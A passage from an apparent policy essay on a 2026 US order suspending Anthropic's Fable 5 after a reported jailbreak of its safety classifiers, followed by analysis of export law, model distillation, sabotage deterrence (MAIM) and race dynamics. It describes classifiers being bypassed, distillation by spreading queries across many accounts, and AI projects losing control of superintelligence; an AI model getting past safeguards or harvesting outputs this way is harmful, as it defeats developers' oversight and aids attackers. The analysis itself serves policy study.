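Anthropic had released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and only selected organisations that defend computer systems could use it. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that might help an attacker. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so keeping those abilities from attackers using Fable 5 depended heavily on the classifiers.

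Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity, soon found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the Commerce Department acted because another company had reported a jailbreak and Anthropic would not pause the release. The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

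The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded to it. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. A source close to the company says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials first called with no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same software flaws. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but if they are right, switching off Fable 5 denied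 attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later it withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing capacity for joint research. DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the withdrawal of the controls to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

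In Schelling's terms, the order was compellence, and the circumstances favoured it. The harm began immediately and grew every day, because Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also had an assurance that Chinese buyers of American chips have never had. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns.

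### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

The order covered anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A company can often guess where a customer is, but location does not reveal nationality. The ban applied to an Indian engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa but not to an American tourist in Paris. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

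Many requests come from software that businesses have connected to a model through an application programming interface (API), rather than from a person who has logged in. The software might be a sales tool that employees in ten countries use. Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that the order could apply to these indirect uses too, and to software that automatically switches to the latest model.

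Even a fairly good nationality check would not have solved the problem. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If 100 million of them were foreigners and a check caught 99 percent, a million would still get through, and each could be a violation. Because the government threatened penalties for letting foreigners in but none for keeping Americans out, Anthropic had good reason to exclude everybody. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose by showing American customers what they lost under the order.

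The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by allowing a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. Anthropic's foreign employees could use it too. Checking that a request comes from a particular company is much easier than checking the nationality of the person who typed it. But a list of permitted users excludes everyone else, and somebody has to decide whom to include.

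### Hosted models and copied weights

Anthropic could comply within hours because it hosts its models. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud suppliers control, and users only send questions and receive answers, so the company can end all access by no longer responding. The government needed no inspectors or foreign cooperation. Hosting also lets a developer watch for misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A host can also restore access almost as quickly as it shut it off.

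None of this works once other people have the weights. They can run the model on their own computers, retrain it to ignore its safeguards and pass it on, and an order to the developer would not affect their copies. To restore the embargo, a government would have to find and delete every copy in every country, because people could make more from any it missed. This is even harder with stolen weights, because the developer may not know who has them or even that they are gone. A government can make it harder to get the chips that run a copy, but it cannot take back the model, so it needs to enforce an embargo on weights before anyone publishes or steals them.

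The American government can therefore switch off only hosted models whose owners obey American law. *The Wrong Lever*, a commentary by adakonig, argues that the order pushes people towards open-weight models, which no government can switch off. There is some evidence that customers will consider these models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to plan for sudden withdrawals, perhaps by using open models they can own. The best Chinese models are only about seven months behind on average, so many businesses might not lose much by switching.

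### Copying a model through its answers

A host can keep a model's weights secret while still sending answers to users, but anyone who collects enough of those answers can distil the model by training another one on them. The new model contains none of the original's weights and learns only the abilities that the answers reveal. Distillation also requires a reasonably good starting model and chips to train it on.

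A developer trying to copy Fable 5 could have asked 1,000 questions a day from each of 1,000 accounts, collecting three million answers in the three days between the model's release and the order. Switching the model off would stop the collection, but the developer would keep the answers it already had.

A ban on foreign users is a weak defence against this, because a foreign developer can open accounts through middlemen. The host can close accounts that send suspiciously many similar questions, but the copier can then spread its questions over more accounts. A short list of approved customers is easier to watch, but a copier's questions would be hard to spot among the millions of legitimate requests a large company on the list may send.

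According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models by questioning them systematically. Outsiders usually find such a charge hard to check. The best evidence is the accuser's own record of accounts and questions, and a false name may hide the real customer. Similar answers from two models are weaker evidence, because the web is full of AI-written text and a developer that trains on web pages picks some of it up unintentionally. To clear itself completely, an accused company would have to open its training data, which few developers anywhere do.

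### Whether access counts as an export

American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The Bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented, because it covered all foreign nationals anywhere.

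*Harvard Law Review* doubts that the department had this power. The letter applied to people from every country, but the rule it cited covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter also did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question never receives its weights or source code, and the Bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The regulations do not count giving a foreigner in the United States the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer as an export, even though people can reverse-engineer it. This weakens an argument the department might make, that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology.

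Rozenshtein finds the legal basis more plausible. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, so they might cover some of a model's answers. That would justify blocking the dangerous answers, but to ban all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, which the two sides disputed. In January the House of Representatives had passed the remote-access bill that the Bureau wanted, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover remote access.

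An order that covered only the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

### Who chooses the users

Developers have also limited access to their own models, and Anthropic did so before the government stepped in. In April 2026 it gave Mythos only to a limited group of companies and institutions because it considered the model too good at finding software flaws for general release. By June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for cyber defence. In September OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

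These restrictions give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. They also deny other customers access, and the company does not have to explain whom it rejects. Because a company can withhold only its own model, a rejected customer may find another supplier, but the alternatives will be much weaker if the withheld model is far ahead of the rest.

A company's decisions can also affect which governments get to test its models. Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, though it gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested every earlier Anthropic model it was offered, and it did test GPT-6 Astra. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older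 Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Companies' lists are becoming harder to distinguish from the government's. On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the list for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners whom the US government had approved. The administration had requested this but had not ordered it. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers let the government examine models before release. In July, the head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process, according to S&P Global (2026). After the order against Anthropic, companies may not regard the process as voluntary.

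Anthropic could apply for licences or challenge the order in court, but foreign governments could do little except lobby. At least one other company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

### How allies and customers reacted

The British government asked for an exemption, but a source told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the European Union had to negotiate with the White House over a private company's product. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber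 experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

*What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that politicians as different as the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders called for Europe to have its own AI. French leaders wanted more support for Mistral, the EU's leading developer. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, since Americans lost access too. But a government deciding whether to run its hospitals or power grid on American models has to consider whether it could lose access to those models overnight, whatever the reason.

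The order also undercut the administration's programme for exporting American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind the programme was evidently no longer relevant to the people making decisions. If foreign customers build or buy substitutes, the United States will have less to withhold next time. The chip controls have the same weakness, but it develops more slowly because building a chip factory takes much longer than switching models.

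### A fast power with few checks

A strong case for orders like this one is that they are fast. If a jailbreak gave attackers the full abilities of Mythos 5, they could do serious damage within days, while a public rule takes months. Officials may also have evidence they cannot publish. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions a report that a Chinese group had accessed the model. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was dangerous, and it agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models. A mistaken shutdown also does limited harm, because a host can restore a model quickly.

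The order did not fit that case very well. American criminals can use a jailbreak too, so a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy. It cut off everyone only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign customers from its American ones. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has flaws that need repair, and asks whether the government can now shut down an AI company's product whenever someone reports one. Kessler said the Bureau had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that no other department had to sign off on the letter, although the departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications.

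Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Some critics see the order as punishment. But two weeks later the administration put pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Because the letter set no standard for models to meet, outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more.

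Courts can check such decisions, but often too slowly. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's March designations in two courts. In August a court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation, while at the end of September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The June order, by contrast, lasted 18 days. Judges can temporarily suspend an order much sooner than they can rule on it, but officials could still impose an order, obtain concessions and withdraw it before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

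Officials who can decide who uses the best models can also reserve them for themselves. Forethought describes this kind of exclusive access as one of the routes to a coup. The June order was a brief and mild example of exclusive access. From 26 to 30 June, some federal agencies and chosen companies could use Mythos 5, while the public could not use even Fable 5.

Several proposals would give the power to block models a clearer legal basis. In July members of the House proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy. In September senators discussed a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. In October Anthropic told California's governor that the government should have to ask a court before blocking a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic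 tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The senators' plan would keep a dangerous model off the market during the dispute, but also a harmless one that officials disliked. Under Anthropic's plan, a dangerous model could remain available until a judge ruled. Another option is an emergency order that expires after a week or two unless a court confirms it. Such an order would be almost as fast as the June letter, and it would force officials to show a judge their evidence.

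## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's superintelligence project

The US government could make Anthropic shut down Fable 5 by sending it a letter, but that would not work on a laboratory in Beijing, and the chip controls would only slow the laboratory down. If Washington believed that a Chinese project was about to build superintelligence, it would have to either persuade China to stop the project or disable it. Beijing would face the same choice over an American project.

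Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could deter states from bidding for AI dominance, because each would expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

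The case for MAIM starts from the danger that a monopoly on superintelligence would pose to rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that the owner of a superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might be able to neutralise other countries' nuclear arsenals. Rivals could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the owner lost control of it. A state that understands this will therefore risk a conflict to stop the project. For now it has the means to do so, because frontier data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies.

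Hendrycks and his colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on the next AI systems. American and Chinese models are only months apart today, but a recursion could turn those months into an unbeatable lead. This argument assumes that AI research compounds, which was also the most important unknown in Sytsma's model.

A worried state starts with covert sabotage that spoils training runs, and can escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the other side a chance to back down. To reduce the danger, the paper recommends that states tell each other which projects would provoke them, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also recommends that they avoid protecting the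 centres so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance, and let rivals verify what the centres are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

### A doctrine without a government

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that it is unclear whether this is a prediction or a recommendation. In a comment on their article, a defender of the proposal conceded the point and separated the two. The prediction is that states can spy on and cripple each other's large AI projects and have reason to do so. The recommendation is that they should keep it that way as technology changes.

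No government is known to have adopted MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts, by most accounts, see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that countries are still working out what AI means for their security policy. President Trump did not sound worried that a lead might provoke sabotage when he boasted in September 2026 that the United States was leading China and would continue to (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

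Secret plans for sabotage may well exist, since cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' computers, but a threat cannot deter a rival that has never heard it.

### When the threat is believable

A state that threatens sabotage has its own version of the cheater's calculation. Suppose that it would suffer harm H if its rival finished first. An attack works with probability s, and the delay it causes is enough to avert the harm with probability d. R is the expected cost of retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile, and the threat therefore believable, only if

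s × d × H > R.

A delay averts nothing by itself, because the rival can start again. It helps only if something changes in the meantime. The threatening state might catch up, for instance, or the two sides might reach an agreement. If there is a 40 percent chance of this in each year, a delay of T years is enough with probability

d = 1 − 0.6ᵀ.

Suppose H is 100 and the attack has a 50 percent chance of working. It also carries a 20 percent risk of a war, which would be a loss of 80 for the attacker, so R is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

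| Delay | d | Expected harm averted | Expected cost of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.64 | 32 | 16 |
| 3 months | 0.12 | 6 | 16 |

With these invented numbers, the delay has to last at least nine months to justify the threat, so a two-year delay is long enough and a three-month delay is not. Repeating the attack that causes a three-month delay doesn't help much. Four successful attacks would delay the project by a year and avert a loss of 40, but running a 20 percent risk of war four times gives a 59 percent chance of war overall, with an expected loss of 47.

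If covert sabotage carries only a 5 percent risk of war, R falls to 4, and even a three-month delay is worth having. States are therefore more likely to carry out small, deniable attacks than large ones, though small attacks are also the least likely to stop a project. *Refining MAIM* (2025) reports this pattern from war games. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. The paper reports that neither sabotage nor even air strikes halted AI development in any game observed, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

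A believable threat may still fail to deter. In an earlier essay for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr pointed out that a state loses its project whether it stops the project itself or a rival destroys it. The target therefore has little to lose by trying. If an attack would destroy data centres worth a tenth of the prize, then L is a tenth of G in the cheater's calculation, and trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is at least 91 percent certain to succeed.

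MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action fail, from deterrence by punishment, which harms the actor even if the action succeeds. Denial is usually less likely to escalate a conflict, but it has to be nearly certain to work when the prize is superintelligence. Otherwise the threatening state must also threaten punishment against things the rival values besides its AI project, which brings the two sides closer to war.

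Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that won't stop. If sabotage is most likely in response to a recursion, the state may choose slower and safer methods. It will have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it continues through several rounds of sabotage, everyone will know what it intends. They doubt that any state would continue under such pressure. But if one did, the result would be a slower race with better information, which is much less than deterrence.

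### Preventing a project instead of punishing an attack

Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack. It does not have to judge what its enemy might do with a weapon that is still under development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, a nuclear first strike pays only if winning is worth more than

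(1 − π)D/π,

where π is the probability that the strike destroys the victim's whole arsenal and D is the damage if it doesn't. If D is 100 and π is 90 percent, winning has to be worth only 11. If π is 10 percent, it has to be worth 900. Missiles hidden in submarines keep π low, so each side can afford to wait.

In the same paper's model of the AI race, a state that threatens sabotage has to strike before its rival finishes building a superintelligence. A rival that has built one and controls it can dominate the other states so completely that they can no longer retaliate. If the rival has lost control, everyone suffers, and punishing it would not help. The threatening state therefore has to act on a prediction. An earlier attack is more likely to succeed, but the evidence for it is weaker.

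Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM means preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of MAD. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, had objected that a victim of sabotage may not know who attacked it, whereas everyone knows where a missile came from. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. They are right about the risk, but a coercive threat also needs an assurance that the attacks will stop once the target complies, and an anonymous attacker cannot make demands or give that assurance.

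Mazarr's more basic objection is that MAIM requires both sides to be permanently able and willing to strike first. In his view, the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could get away with striking first.

### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem. If each step is only slightly more alarming than the last, a rival never reaches an obvious moment to attack. Hendrycks offers a specific red line: thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. But research becomes automated gradually, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering.

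MIRI also thinks this red line comes much too late. Once AI systems can run their own research, a state might be very close to a decisive advantage, leaving others little time to notice and respond. Setting the line earlier, at dangerous abilities, creates other problems. A model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too, developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often add abilities after the main training.

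Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". States could begin with a rough line and clarify it in talks, and an early act of mild sabotage would show that someone had crossed it.

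The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, leaving only Washington's response uncertain. A foreign government may not notice a recursion, and the state running one could sincerely deny that its research was fully automated. MIRI would rather draw the line at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see much more easily, but that rule would also restrict a great deal of AI that threatens nobody.

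### What outsiders can see

A government's view of a foreign AI project depends on what its spies and satellites can find. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article in the magazine AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, argues that governments will often look at the wrong things. Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms, such as those behind DeepSeek's R1, also matter. A breakthrough could also happen faster than analysts can understand it, and at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites, are developing frontier models. The spying may itself cause a crisis, because an agent checking on a rival's progress looks just like one stealing its secrets.

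Missing a dangerous project could leave a state at its rival's mercy, and a false alarm could start a war over something harmless, such as a stockpile of chips for a national cloud service. False alarms are likely even with good intelligence if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 suspicious projects are real bids, and that analysts judge 90% of each kind correctly. They will flag 9 of the real bids and 19 of the 190 harmless projects, so about two thirds of the alarms will be false. In the earlier example, this reduces the expected benefit of the two-year delay from 32 to about 10, which is less than the harm from retaliation.

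Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility because states that fear sabotage have a reason to let others inspect their data centres. MIRI finds this circular because a threat needs a red line that the threatening state can monitor, but that state may not be able to monitor it until the threat has secured access. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, which MIRI describes as blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

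Mutual fear might still lead two governments to accept inspections voluntarily, since both would gain from fewer false alarms. But the inspections would have to start before either side believed the other was close to success, because after that each would have more to hide.

### Protected and rebuilt projects

To make its AI project harder to attack, a state can spread it over many sites or put it underground. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues believe that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence over racing but warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, having lost the less escalatory options.

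Hendrycks and Khoja count on a state in a hurry being tempted to skip protection, because fortifying data centres, screening staff and securing supply chains would take years and slow down its research. They would also treat heavy fortification as a warning sign. But governments have ordinary reasons to protect an industry this valuable from thieves and hackers. A rule against protection would leave both sides' AI companies exposed to criminals and smaller states as well as to each other.

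Even an unprotected project can recover from sabotage. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a developer that discovers after three weeks that saboteurs have spoiled a run can go back to the last good copy and lose three weeks of work. Damage to hardware lasts longer, but it is hard to damage enough machines. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian enrichment centrifuges, which probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An operator whose chips began to fail could switch off the rest while it looked for the cause.

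Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest answer is that a powerful state could block the supply chain for months or years. Since a new chip factory takes years to build, destroying the existing ones could certainly cause a two-year delay. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, so the attack would hit a third country and deprive much of the world of chips, possibly including the attacker. The attacks that would cause a long enough delay are also the ones most likely to start a war.

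### The risk of war

The target of sabotage can threaten to retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, for example, left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and so never carry out its threat of sabotage. They add that the world regards training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that data centres can become targets in a war that has already begun, but they are little evidence of whether a state would start a war over AI.

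Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and threatening to sabotage its project is self-defence. They argue that the danger of war comes from the race, not from MAIM, and that MAIM's escalation ladder and talks would give states ways to slow down.

They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. But a doctrine can increase the danger. AI Frontiers describes how each side could expect the other to attack if it suspected a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The escalation ladder helps only if both sides have time to climb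 it slowly, and a fast recursion would not give them that time.

### Leaders that threaten and followers that strike early

MAIM is mutual only while both sides can hurt each other. A state that gets far enough ahead can use AI to defend its own data centres and find weaknesses in everyone else's. In the earlier example, if its defences cut the expected harm from retaliation from 16 to 4, attacking is worthwhile even for a delay of only three months. It could then threaten any state that tried to catch up, without any state being able to threaten it back. Mutual deterrence would have become denial, with the leader enforcing its own monopoly. Bertrand Russell wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly in a similar way, though his aim was international control. At least one analyst has argued that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres if China were about to reach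 AGI first.

A state that is falling behind may decide to attack while it still can. If the leader's improving defences will soon cut an attack's chance of success from 50 to 20 percent, the expected benefit of the two-year delay will drop from 32 to about 13, below the attack's cost of 16. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

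Stealing the weights could reduce this pressure. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft also destroys nothing, but it gives another state a dangerous model and an incentive to keep developing it.

The risk of a preventive attack depends as much on leaders' beliefs about AI as on the technology itself. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, examines what creates pressure for such an attack. The newsletter Import AI summarized the study as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This makes advising governments difficult. To prevent a disaster, leaders need to understand what superintelligence might do, but that understanding may also give them a reason to attack.

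Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would give the two strongest states a veto over other countries' AI. The United States or China could probably cripple a project in India or Europe, whose governments could do much less to stop an American or Chinese one. Other countries would be subject to a ban that they had never agreed to and could not enforce against the United States or China.

### The Manhattan Trap

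Some Americans draw the opposite conclusion from the same premises, arguing that if superintelligence brings dominance, the United States has to build it first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the reasons for racing are also reasons against it. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival.

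On those assumptions, a rival with nuclear weapons would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The rival would hold back only if it didn't understand the danger, didn't know about the project or expected to win the race itself. But a rival that didn't understand the danger would not be racing, so the United States would not need to beat it. A project this large would be hard to keep secret. And if the rival had a good chance of winning, the United States would have no safe lead. Better security does not solve the problem either, because a rival that can no longer keep pace by stealing the research has more reason to attack.

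A project that survived all this would still have to keep control of the AI it built. A decisive advantage over every other military and AI system implies extremely fast progress, which leaves less time to develop methods of control. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and a race that Americans justified as a defence of democracy could end democracy in the United States.

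Katzke and Futerman therefore think states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If q is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is the better choice when

10q > 2q + (1 − q),

or when q is above 1/9. An 11 percent chance that the other side will cooperate is enough.

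That low figure comes from assuming that winning the race is worth little more than both sides losing it. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the required probability would be 50 percent. If it got more than 10, each side would want to race whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan's model of a joint pause is a prisoner's dilemma because a successful breakout is worth more than mutual restraint. The dispute is about how bad victory would be. A leader who is confident of controlling a superintelligence and wants dominance as well as survival will not see a trust dilemma.

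*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models when a halt would serve a state's own interests. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Neither paper's model can show how much danger governments believe there is.

Trust can fail even when both sides fear the result. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent risk that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If verification cut the second risk to 5 percent, the United States would hold back. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. MIRI's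 point about general abilities gives reason to doubt this, since the companies that sell chatbots and coding tools use the same chips and much the same methods to pursue superintelligence.

### Riding out the transition

RAND has developed an alternative to both racing and sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry hard to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means surviving it and responding afterwards. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes and to leave the government with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

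Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" is similar but adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would stay close to the frontier and watch the other carefully. He admits that the promises alone would carry little weight because the two countries trust each other so little. Most of the protection would come from dispersing and fortifying AI facilities and preparing society for attacks and accidents.

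Protecting data centres is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to keep them vulnerable. In the earlier example, if protection lowers an attack's chance of success from 50 to 20 percent, even a two-year delay is not worth the risk of war. Neither side then has to fear a surprise attack, so neither has to hurry. But protection also makes it harder to stop a state that really is bidding for dominance.

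The choice between these strategies depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects thousands of small steps, uneven progress across fields, and long delays before discoveries turn into usable weapons. A country that kept up reasonably well would then never face a moment when it had to attack or submit. If recursive self-improvement instead gave one project an overwhelming lead within months, fortified data centres would do little to protect its rivals, and their other defences could also fail if the new weapons were good enough. Fortifying data centres also does nothing to stop a rival from losing control of its superintelligence, and the rival's own fortifications would protect its project from outsiders trying to shut it down.

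## Checking how another country uses its AI chips

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of their AI training runs. Each would want evidence that the other was keeping to the limit, but the records that could provide it contain valuable secrets. A data centre's logs can reveal a company's training methods, its customers' questions and, if the armed forces use the same chips, military plans. A country might therefore refuse to share these records even if it was keeping to the limit.

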